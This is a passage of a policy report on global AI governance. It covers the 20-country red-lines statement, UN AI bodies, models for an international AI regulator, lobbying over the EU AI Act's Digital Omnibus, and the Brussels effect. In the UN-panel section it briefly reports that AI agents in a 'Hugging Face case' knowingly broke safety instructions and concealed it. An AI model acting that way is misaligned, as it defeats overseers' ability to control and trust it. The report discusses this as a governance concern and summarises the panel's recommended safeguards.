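Eight EU countries signed at the launch, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to do so. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

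António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the statement (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Moës, speaking as head of The Future Society, said that governments would now have to commit diplomatic, political and financial capital (Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*). The statement does not commit any money or set a date.

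President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Karadeglija dates the statement to the same day as the speech, but the Finnish text is dated the day before. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

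France had called that meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of two American developers asked for more cooperation than their own government would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

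The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The United States was therefore willing to cooperate with China on a specific danger, but not to accept an institution with authority over AI.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN already has two AI bodies, both new. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, co-chair it. On the day of the 20-country statement, the panel published a brief on AI agents. It concluded from the Hugging Face case that agents can knowingly break safety instructions and hide having done so. The panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. It said developers should limit the tools agents can use, record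 and monitor what they do, and be able to cut them off.

The panel can give governments a shared account of the risks, which they need before they can agree on thresholds. It has no power to make OpenAI hand over a model or follow its advice.

Governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026. It includes countries that belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it cannot bind anyone. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led its work on safe and secure AI, said in September that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls that week but said the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

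### The EU tries again after the midterms

The EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, says Brussels hoped that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

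Each of these routes has an obstacle. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president decides what American diplomats agree to. The G7 and the G20 work by consensus, so the United States can block a decision in either. France made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency, but that presidency ends on 31 December, and the United States is next in the usual rotation. The UN includes nearly every country, but the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

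### Would inspectors work for AI?

The supporters of a new body have different models in mind, and the three main ones differ in what they check.

| | International Atomic Energy Agency | Financial Stability Board | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty | G20 decision | G7 summit declaration |
| What it checks | Nuclear material and sites | National financial policies | National laws and regulators on money laundering |
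| Pressure on a country that falls short | Referral to the UN Security Council | Criticism from other members | Public lists that make banks wary of the country |
| What an AI version would need | Inspectors with access to models and data centres | National authorities with similar powers | Members willing to restrict trade in AI |

The best argument for a new body is that the risks extend beyond any one regulator's jurisdiction. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious incidents (Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026)). They argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

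Verification is the main weakness of the nuclear model. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but an AI model is a set of files that a company can copy or alter in minutes. The chips that train it are easier to monitor, and records from data centres could reveal an unusually large training run. But inspectors would need access to the model itself to check whether the company had tested it honestly and whether testers had seen the version that customers use. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give that access to a body that employs the other's officials.

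Robert Trager's *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, therefore proposes a body without inspectors. Trager, an Oxford researcher who also signed the red lines call, takes the Financial Action Task Force as his model. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration and has grown from 16 members to 40. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. The task force examines whether a country's laws and regulators stop money laundering. If they don't, it puts the country on a public list, and banks elsewhere become reluctant to do business there.

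An international AI body would set safety standards, which members would write into national law. It would then certify the countries that met the standards, and members would trade AI technology only with those countries. The body could check from public documents, without a site visit, whether the United States, for example, required companies to report incidents. It would also collect data from the firms that supply computing power. Trager thinks governments could set it up within months.

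The proposal avoids the hardest part of verification, but a law that requires incident reports doesn't prove that companies send them. The proposal also depends on the members' ability to put pressure on the two leading AI powers. The Financial Action Task Force could rely on American support and on banks' need for dollars, whereas an AI body might have to act against the United States. Trager points out that other countries control essential supplies, such as Dutch machines for making chips, German optics and South Korean memory. To use that leverage, they would have to withhold these goods from a major customer that also helps to defend them. He expects Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do, which would make such a confrontation unnecessary, but the evidence from September suggests that Washington would not.

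American membership would not guarantee American commitment either. The United States helped to shape the Council of Europe's treaty but has not ratified it. The former OECD official recalls that it also left the OECD's 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax when Trump returned to office.

### No new body, stronger forums or a small coalition

Opponents of a new body include people who agree on little else. Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter because he thinks the recent incidents mainly show engineering mistakes. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, suspects leading American companies want a slowdown so they can stay ahead.

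AlgorithmWatch opposes the plan because it wants tougher action sooner. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the AI Act and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Virkkunen also replied to the scientists that the AI Act could handle the risks. This is the best case against waiting for a new institution, since prosecutors and the AI Office already have powers they can use. But relying on these powers would leave most of the world dependent on decisions in Washington and Brussels. A hospital in Kenya, for example, might need an American prosecutor to act.

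Strengthening existing forums would avoid some of the delay. For example, the OECD could ask its members to make its incident format compulsory, and the red lines campaign suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help with verification. These bodies already have staff and working relationships. But the OECD and the G7 exclude China and usually need American agreement, so giving them real authority could be nearly as hard as creating a new body.

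A small coalition could start without either power. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members require independent audits and testing before release for access to their combined markets (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and LaForge and Orr want them to agree on red lines in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, six months after the campaign's deadline. Von der Leyen has already offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation, verification and early warning.

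The coalition could keep an untested model out of its markets, but it could not inspect one that a company used only in its own laboratories, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began. It would also have to stay united under American pressure, and India, Japan and France did not sign even the non-binding statement at its launch. Sharing incident reports would be the easiest first step, because a government can pass on what it knows about an attack without a developer's permission.

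## How much have think tanks and civil society changed the outcome?

Think tanks and civil society organisations have changed some provisions, but researchers have not shown that these groups decided any major rule on frontier AI. The evidence of influence is strongest for the EU's Code of Practice, because people from policy institutes helped to write it. The evidence is weaker for the AI Act, because others asked for much the same things as the think tanks. Rights groups had their clearest defeat in 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules despite their campaign. That revision did not change the main duties for general-purpose models, although Meta had asked the EU to pause the whole Act.

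### Testing a claim of influence

The easiest test of influence is to compare a proposal with the final text. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares industry's requests with the amendments that the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus. It quotes Meta's request to pause the AI Act, for instance, but the Commission proposed to postpone only part of it. A close match shows that officials and lobbyists wanted the same thing, but not that one persuaded the other. Analysts can also distort the result by choosing the requests that succeeded.

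Software can reduce this bias by comparing every document in a collection. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matches lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches, then checks the matches against published meetings and retweets. Loehr (2022), in a master's thesis at Lund University, used algorithms to measure lobbying success in the EU and found that a small coalition of civil society groups did better than expected. But these programs still measure similarity, and two people can use the same words because both took them from a third person.

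A proposal published after a decision did not cause it, but publication before a decision rarely proves influence. The Future Society published its three-tier blueprint three months before the deal on the AI Act, early enough to affect the deal, but companies and governments were also lobbying the negotiators in those months.

Officials' accounts of whose papers they used are often the only direct evidence of influence. But officials have a reason to play down that influence, and campaigners have a reason to exaggerate it because their funders want results. Documents written during the negotiations are more reliable. For example, in comments that the Council of the EU collected in early 2026, Ireland supported a new ban on sexual deepfakes and fixed dates for the delayed AI rules. The comments show Ireland's position but not who persuaded it to take that position.

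Lobbying records show who had access to officials, but not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 as meetings with corporate interests. Earlier, while negotiators were still working on the Act, it had put the share at 86% for senior Commission officials and 66% for members of the Parliament.

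The hardest question is what would have happened without think tanks and civil society. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of lobbying on EU privacy law, notes that the drafting of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely followed party lines. If a legislator would have supported stronger privacy rules anyway, a group that supplied the wording had less influence than the text suggests. Comparing many similar laws would help researchers answer this question, but the EU has written only one AI Act.

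### What the studies have found

Few researchers have studied civil society's part in these negotiations directly. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, approached 17 organisations involved in the AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty or both. Six agreed to interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. All six said that opportunities to take part in the treaty negotiations had narrowed after the preparatory stage. One said its influence was limited to promoting particular arguments and persuading a few countries, and another called the open letters ineffective. Two others counted the treaty's human rights language among the results of their work.

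The interviews record how participants saw their own influence, and the 11 organisations that did not take part may have seen theirs differently. The interviews are more useful as evidence of how lobbying works. Interviewees described building relationships with policymakers over several years, and some contact with parliamentary assistants during the AI Act negotiations took place over WhatsApp. Groups far from Brussels found this kind of access hard to get.

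Civil society has had a similar experience at the international AI summits. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, the 2026 summit in New Delhi gave civil society groups and researchers more ways to take part, but not yet meaningful influence over decisions.

Research on corporate influence has a different weakness. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of news articles published around major AI events, which identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act in an industry's interest. News coverage can show which techniques journalists noticed, but not how far each one changed a law.

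### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Rights groups objected to three of its changes to the AI Act in particular:

- **A delay:** the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, would apply later, on a timetable that depended on when technical standards were ready.
- **Less registration:** some providers of AI for these uses can decide that their own system is not high-risk. They would no longer have to list it in a public EU database.
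- **More use of sensitive data:** more companies could process data on subjects such as ethnicity to find and correct bias in their systems.

Industry had asked for all three, as Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl show. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, wanted to delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after the standards came out and to abolish registration. Google wanted the permission to use sensitive data extended to all AI systems and general-purpose models. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, DigitalEurope rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about its lobbying, and Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond.

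The Commission had tested its ideas at five workshops, which it called "reality checks". Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

#### The campaign and the deal

More than 133 organisations and experts had already urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. Shortly before the trilogues, Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now and 37 other organisations asked the Parliament and the governments to reject the Omnibus altogether. They argued in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the Commission had gone far beyond the technical changes it had promised, had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately.

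Negotiators failed to agree in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, and Reuters (2026) described the result as "watered-down" rules. Amnesty and eight allies urged the Parliament and the governments to reject this deal too, saying it would encourage more industry lobbying (Amnesty International, *EU*), but both approved it.

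The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. If recruitment software wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, its provider will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on testing and documentation. The applicant will have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

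The Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with these fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). This gave companies and the public certainty about the timing, but the groups did not get the earlier protection they wanted.

#### What the groups saved

The registration duty survived, although providers have to enter less information. The open letter did not cause this, because the Parliament and the Council had already restored the duty, and the signatories thanked them for it. Earlier pressure may have helped. When the Commission's plan came out, Daniel Leufer of Access Now called it the Act's "most ridiculous loophole". Without an account from the negotiators, nobody can say how much his criticism mattered.

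The deal also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers tools designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with them and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The 40 organisations had not asked for the ban in their letter, so it is not evidence that their campaign worked.

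#### What stayed the same for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change the main duties of model providers or the date when enforcement began. Meta's request for a pause therefore failed for the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI.

A few changes affected model providers indirectly. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same group of companies makes both the model and the system. It also gained responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the law's preamble, the Commission should give the Office enough staff, including permanent technical experts, but the preamble does not set a number. Providers of general-purpose models may now also use sensitive data to correct bias where strictly necessary, as Google had asked.

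#### The case for simplification

Supporters of the Omnibus say companies could not have complied properly in August 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that oversee and certify high-risk systems. A small company selling recruitment software would have had to meet the rules without an official standard showing how, and might have paid for tests that the later standard made useless.

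They also want to remove duplication. If the law on toys or medical devices already protects people as well as the AI Act does, the Commission can now limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, a deputy minister speaking for Cyprus's presidency, said the changes would give businesses more legal certainty and help innovation. The Council traced the project to two reports on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, both former Italian prime ministers. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the Act's benefits for society, safety and fundamental rights will remain.

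The missing standards are a good reason for a delay, and the open letter does not explain how companies should have managed without them. Ending registration is harder to justify on those grounds, because a provider does not need a technical standard to enter a system in a database. Without an impact assessment from the Commission, it is also hard to judge whether the savings justify 16 more months without the rules.

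### Money, staff and access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, another account of the study, reports that the industry has the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. By May 2026, the 23 biggest spenders alone were declaring €73 million. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These sums cover all EU lobbying, of which AI is only a part.

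No equivalent total exists for non-profits because, since 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have declared their whole budget in the EU's register and cannot give a separate figure for lobbying. Staff numbers are easier to compare. In September 2024 The Future Society declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and had held seven high-level meetings with the Commission, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024).

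The industry's figures allow a rough estimate of what those two people would cost:

€151 million ÷ 890 lobbyists ≈ €170,000 per lobbyist

2 × €170,000 = €340,000

That is about a thirtieth of what Meta declares, and a non-profit probably pays less.

The figures for companies are also uncertain, because the register is voluntary and has no effective penalties. After the two watchdogs complained about errors in 2025, officials and companies changed entries worth €47.7 million. Only €2.5 million of this was increases. The rest was reductions and deletions, so the register had been overstating some spending as well as missing some.

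NGOs have also lost access. According to Table.Media figures cited by LobbyControl, their share of meetings with commissioners' closest advisers fell from 22% under the previous Commission to 16% under the present one. Companies and business associations together had 69%. These figures cover meetings on all subjects, not only AI.

Lack of money limits what civil society can do even when officials invite it to take part. Ki and colleagues heard that groups relied on volunteers, missed conferences because of travel costs, and could rarely afford full-time technical experts. In a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, only 17% of respondents said their organisation tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI, though about a third wanted to.

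But spending does not guarantee results. Meta declares higher spending than any other company and did not get the pause it wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks that two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, did more to weaken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in 2023, because the French and German governments supported them. Even those governments did not get the purely voluntary system they wanted.

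### Who funds the outside groups?

Some think tanks depend partly on money from the companies whose regulation they study. CEPS, for example, has several large technology companies among its paying members. LobbyControl describes another, the Center for Data Innovation, as funded by large technology companies. The center urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws".

SOMO, a Dutch research centre that investigates multinational companies, asked several organisations about corporate funding and published their replies. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* responds that the funders are corporations, not charities, and that think tanks such as the American ITIF cannot ignore the combined effect of what these companies pay for. A think tank can still reach sound conclusions with corporate money, and it may refuse to let members influence its findings. The larger concern is which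 questions it chooses to study, because readers can check its published arguments but not research that was never commissioned.

The same concern applies to safety-focused institutes, many of which depend on philanthropists worried about extreme risks from AI. Critics fear that such donors shift attention from people AI already harms to speculative dangers. Elon Musk, for example, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI is now subject to the AI Act.

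The institutes can reply that most donors gain nothing commercially from stricter rules, and that without philanthropy only companies could afford technical experts. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for duties that would apply to xAI, so Musk's donation evidently did not make it an ally of his company. These points answer the charge that institutes serve their funders' business interests more fully than the charge that they favour their funders' concerns.

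Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the watchdogs that compile the most widely quoted lobbying figures, also campaign for "firewalls" to limit companies' access to officials. Their spending totals deserve more trust than their conclusions about what the money achieved, because the totals come from public declarations that anyone can check.

### Rights groups and safety institutes

Fenner, in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, analysed policy and campaign documents on the AI Act and found two camps in Brussels. Established digital-rights groups concentrated on fundamental rights, while newer organisations that work only on AI wanted the law to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Fenner attributes the split to differences in the groups' institutions, organisation and funding.

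The Omnibus campaign followed the same division. The 40 signatories of the open letter included none of the main safety institutes, such as The Future Society, SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute. They had less at stake, because the rules they cared about most were not changing.

The two camps rarely ask for opposite rules, but they compete for officials' time and for space in the text. For example, if the AI Office concentrated its staff on the most capable models, as SaferAI wants, fewer people could examine a chatbot that discriminates. But there is no sign that safety institutes asked the drafters of the Code of Practice to make assessing discrimination optional.

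They also disagree about whether to seek new international agreements, as The Future Society and CeSIA do, or to focus on enforcing existing laws, as AlgorithmWatch prefers.

Safety-focused groups and rights groups have worked together when both were losing access. In July 2023, for example, the safety-focused Pour Demain joined rights groups in protesting against the closed drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty. In *Battle in Strasbourg*, Müller presented their joint statement as a defence against narrow state interests and corporate lobbying.

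### The cases compared

| Case | What outside groups asked for | What they obtained | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: coverage of general-purpose AI | Future of Life Institute: duties on all developers | Light duties for most, stricter ones for the top models | Weak: others had raised the issue first, and ChatGPT changed the debate |
| AI Act: tiers | The Future Society: three tiers, based on training compute | Two tiers, with a higher threshold | Weak to moderate: similar text and suitable timing, but no account from negotiators |
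| Code of Practice: safety | Safety institutes: independent testing before release | Required, with two exceptions | Moderate to strong: people from policy institutes helped to write the Code |
| Code of Practice: rights | Rights groups: compulsory assessment of discrimination | Providers decide whether it is a systemic risk | No sign of success: the drafts moved towards Google's and Microsoft's request |
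| Council of Europe treaty: companies | Equal rules for companies and governments | A looser duty for companies | Weak: the EU also opposed leaving companies out |
| OECD reporting framework | Bogen and colleagues: separate questions for different organisations, and answers that readers can compare | Both, four months later | Moderate: close match and timing, but the OECD may already have planned the changes |
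| AI Omnibus: the whole law | Rights groups: rejection | Adopted, with delays of 12 to 16 months | Clear defeat |
| AI Omnibus: registration | Rights groups: keep the duty in full | Kept, with less information | Weak to moderate: early public criticism, but no account from negotiators |
| Global red lines | CeSIA, The Future Society and others: an agreement by the end of 2026 | No agreement by early December | No sign of success so far |

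## Can the EU lead the world through its rules alone?

EU rules already influence companies outside Europe, but they are unlikely to set the world's standard for frontier AI alone. Leading American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and they also learn about the models they sell elsewhere from the safety tests they run for the EU. But a developer can launch a model later in Europe or add safeguards only for European users. The closest foreign equivalents, laws in California and New York, draw more on American proposals than on the AI Act. The US government opposes the EU's digital rules and has threatened tariffs over them.

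### What is the Brussels effect?

The Brussels effect occurs when EU rules spread abroad because firms or governments adopt them without being obliged to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014). Dow Chemical, for example, made all its production comply with EU chemicals law, including products it sold elsewhere.

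Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies follow an EU rule worldwide, and a de jure one when other governments write the rule into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that has already paid to meet the EU's rule has a reason to ask its own government to impose it on domestic competitors. A company that follows the rule only for its European customers is simply complying with EU law, which does not count as a Brussels effect.

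Bradford sets five conditions:

1. The market is large. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts barely affected them, but Japanese and Korean carmakers with many European customers adapted.
2. The regulator has the expertise, staff and powers to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are strict. A company that wants a single standard will choose the strictest one it faces.
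4. The targets cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe when product rules tighten, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
5. Companies cannot cheaply split the product by market. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the two American companies could not merge only in America.

A regulator that meets the first four conditions can make foreign companies obey its rules in its own market. Its rules become global only if companies also find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than only in Europe.

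### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and American companies are their main suppliers of AI models, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026). These companies have sales to lose in the EU, but the threat of losing that market is weaker when demand is high elsewhere. A developer short of computing power could sell customers in America or Asia the capacity it had reserved for Europeans.

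The EU has strong enforcement powers but few staff. Only 38 people at the AI Office were working on AI safety in July. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had a similar problem. A 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Ireland's regulator, which is responsible for several of the largest technology companies, had left 98% of its major cases unresolved. The GDPR still spread abroad, so slow enforcement does not rule out a Brussels effect. But judging whether a frontier model is safe enough is harder than checking a privacy policy, and a company that expects no competent check has less reason to change its model.

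The AI Act is strict by international standards, but the Code of Practice lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies that apply the code worldwide would therefore spread its procedure more than a common level of safety.

European consumers cannot easily escape the Act, because it applies wherever the developer is based. Start-ups and investors can leave the EU, and a multinational might move some of its work to an office elsewhere.

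### Splitting a model by place or time

The fifth condition is the hardest to judge for frontier models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, explain that whether it is met depends on how early in development a company has to separate the European version from the rest, a step they call "forking".

Suppose a developer satisfies the AI Office by removing dangerous biology from its training data. To sell an unrestricted version elsewhere, it would have to train a second model, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would probably sell the safer model everywhere. If it instead adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, it can switch the filter on only for users with European internet addresses. Tesla did something similar in 2019, when a software update limited its Autopilot driving system only in Europe. The Code of Practice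 accepts both kinds of safeguard, so the protection people outside Europe get depends on which one the company chooses.

Rules on testing and security spread more easily. A developer that tests a model for the EU can use the results everywhere at almost no extra cost, and securing the model's parameters protects every customer. But if a rule required people to review a model's answers, the cost would grow with the number of users. Facebook, for example, employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, by one estimate Siegmann and Anderljung cite.

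Companies can also split the market by launching elsewhere first and taking on the EU's compliance costs later, as Siegmann and Anderljung warned they might. Because the Code ties the model report to the EU launch, Americans could use a model for months before the AI Office saw the full case for releasing it. A company that delays its EU launch risks releasing a frontier model that is already out of date, but it can decide whether to take that risk.

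Meta showed in 2024 that a developer could do without Europe for a while. It withheld from the EU new Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The AI Act's duties for model providers did not yet apply, and Meta's main dispute with regulators at the time was about using Europeans' personal data for training. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers a study that also attributed slower rollouts to data protection rules. US export controls caused the EU's long wait to test Claude Mythos Preview. These cases are evidence that Europe can get models late, but not that the AI Act causes the delay.

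### The first detailed forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They expected companies and governments abroad to adopt parts of the AI Act. They were most confident about companies selling high-risk products such as medical devices and software for managing workers, because multinational firms sell similar versions of these in many countries. They were less sure about creditworthiness checks and government uses, which already differ from country to country.

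They thought large general-purpose models might also comply with EU rules worldwide, even though the Commission's draft did not yet cover them, because developers would want the products that customers built on their models to meet EU requirements from the start. Alex Engler was more sceptical that year in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels effect*, published by Brookings.

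Nobody can yet test the forecast about high-risk products, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for them until at least December 2027. The forecast about governments has done less well. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because China had borrowed from EU laws before. They also noted that China had begun to write its own AI rules, and it continued to do so. Between 2021 and 2025 it enacted more sector-specific AI rules than any other jurisdiction, according to IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026).

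### What companies have done

American companies' signatures on the Code of Practice are good evidence that the EU can influence developers abroad, but weaker evidence of a Brussels effect. EU law already imposed the underlying duties on these companies, and signing does not commit them to follow the Code for models they sell only outside the EU.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's data on almost 3,000 companies has the same limitation. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States (The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*). Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) said these non-EU companies had no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company based abroad is not exempt if it sells in the EU. Companies can also mention the Act without changing their products.

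Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests a more modest way for the rules to spread. Developers already have to document their tests for the AI Office. If regulators in other countries accept the same documents, developers save money by reusing them, and EU requirements become the usual way to show that a model is safe. This would work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want an AI industry may prefer their own tests, even expensive ones, because such tests help build local expertise.

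Kenya, for example, could ask for the model report a developer prepares for the EU instead of designing its own report. It would have to get the report from the company or reach an agreement for the EU to share it.

### Did other governments copy the EU?

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The EU's Code has similar measures, but California had American precedents to work from. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure as SB 53, before EU negotiators had agreed on theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed a stricter Californian bill in 2024.

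New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul presented as building on California's law. Both states' laws and the EU's Code also draw on safety frameworks that developers had already begun to publish, so their similarities seem to come more from this shared source than from copying. The EU may still have made the state laws easier to pass, since companies that had written a framework to comply with the Code had less to lose from a Californian requirement to publish one.

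South Korea probably borrowed more from the EU. It passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, months after the EU's law entered into force. The Act has a similar category of "high-impact" uses with extra duties. But its safety duties for the most powerful models begin at 10^26 operations, as in California, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000. Japan chose a lighter law in 2025, with no fines.

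Many governments now also want AI industries of their own, with national companies building models trained on local languages, so they have a reason to write rules that suit those companies. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that this makes the Brussels effect weaker for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) goes further and calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism", because poorer countries bear costs from rules that Europeans designed.

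Bradford had rejected that phrase in 2014 because she saw the EU's influence as mainly an accidental result of building its single market. The AI Act's influence is harder to call accidental, because Brookings reported that EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass it quickly. But the EU can seek to influence other countries without forcing them, and Japan was free to choose differently.

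### Did the AI Act go global with the treaty?

When the Council of Europe's Framework Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, Ursula von der Leyen wrote on X that the AI Act "goes global" (De La Feld, 2024, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*). The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, including Japan and Mexico, had helped negotiate the text.

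The Council of Europe's AI treaty shares some ideas with the EU's AI Act, including attention to risk throughout a system's life. But both took their definition of AI from the OECD, and the treaty's looser duties for companies allowed the United States to sign it without accepting anything like the AI Act.

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* describes how a treaty could spread EU rules "at one remove", once non-EU countries write it into their own laws. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention. Von der Leyen's claim was therefore premature at best, and it was wrong for frontier AI.

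### Tariffs and political pressure

Bradford argued that foreign governments could do little about the Brussels effect. If they passed stricter rules than the EU's, their own companies would face more regulation, and sanctions were an imperfect response. She expected disagreements among EU members to be the main limit on the EU's power.

President Trump has tested that argument. He threatened substantial tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026). A tariff can put pressure on the EU even if it does nothing for Google, because German carmakers or French winemakers might bear the cost and would then have a reason to lobby their governments against the next fine.

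So far the threat has not stopped the AI Office, which began sending information requests to developers the following month. OpenAI and Google also said they would keep cooperating with the Commission and comply with the new rules. But outsiders cannot tell whether fear of tariffs has made the Commission more cautious about fines.

Bradford's point about internal disagreement has held up better. France and Germany have pressed for a higher compute threshold, and the EU delayed the high-risk rules after industry lobbying. US politicians are also divided. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that year against a ten-year ban on such laws, and the governors of California, Colorado and New York said they would keep enforcing theirs.

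### Do strict rules weaken Europe's industry and its influence?

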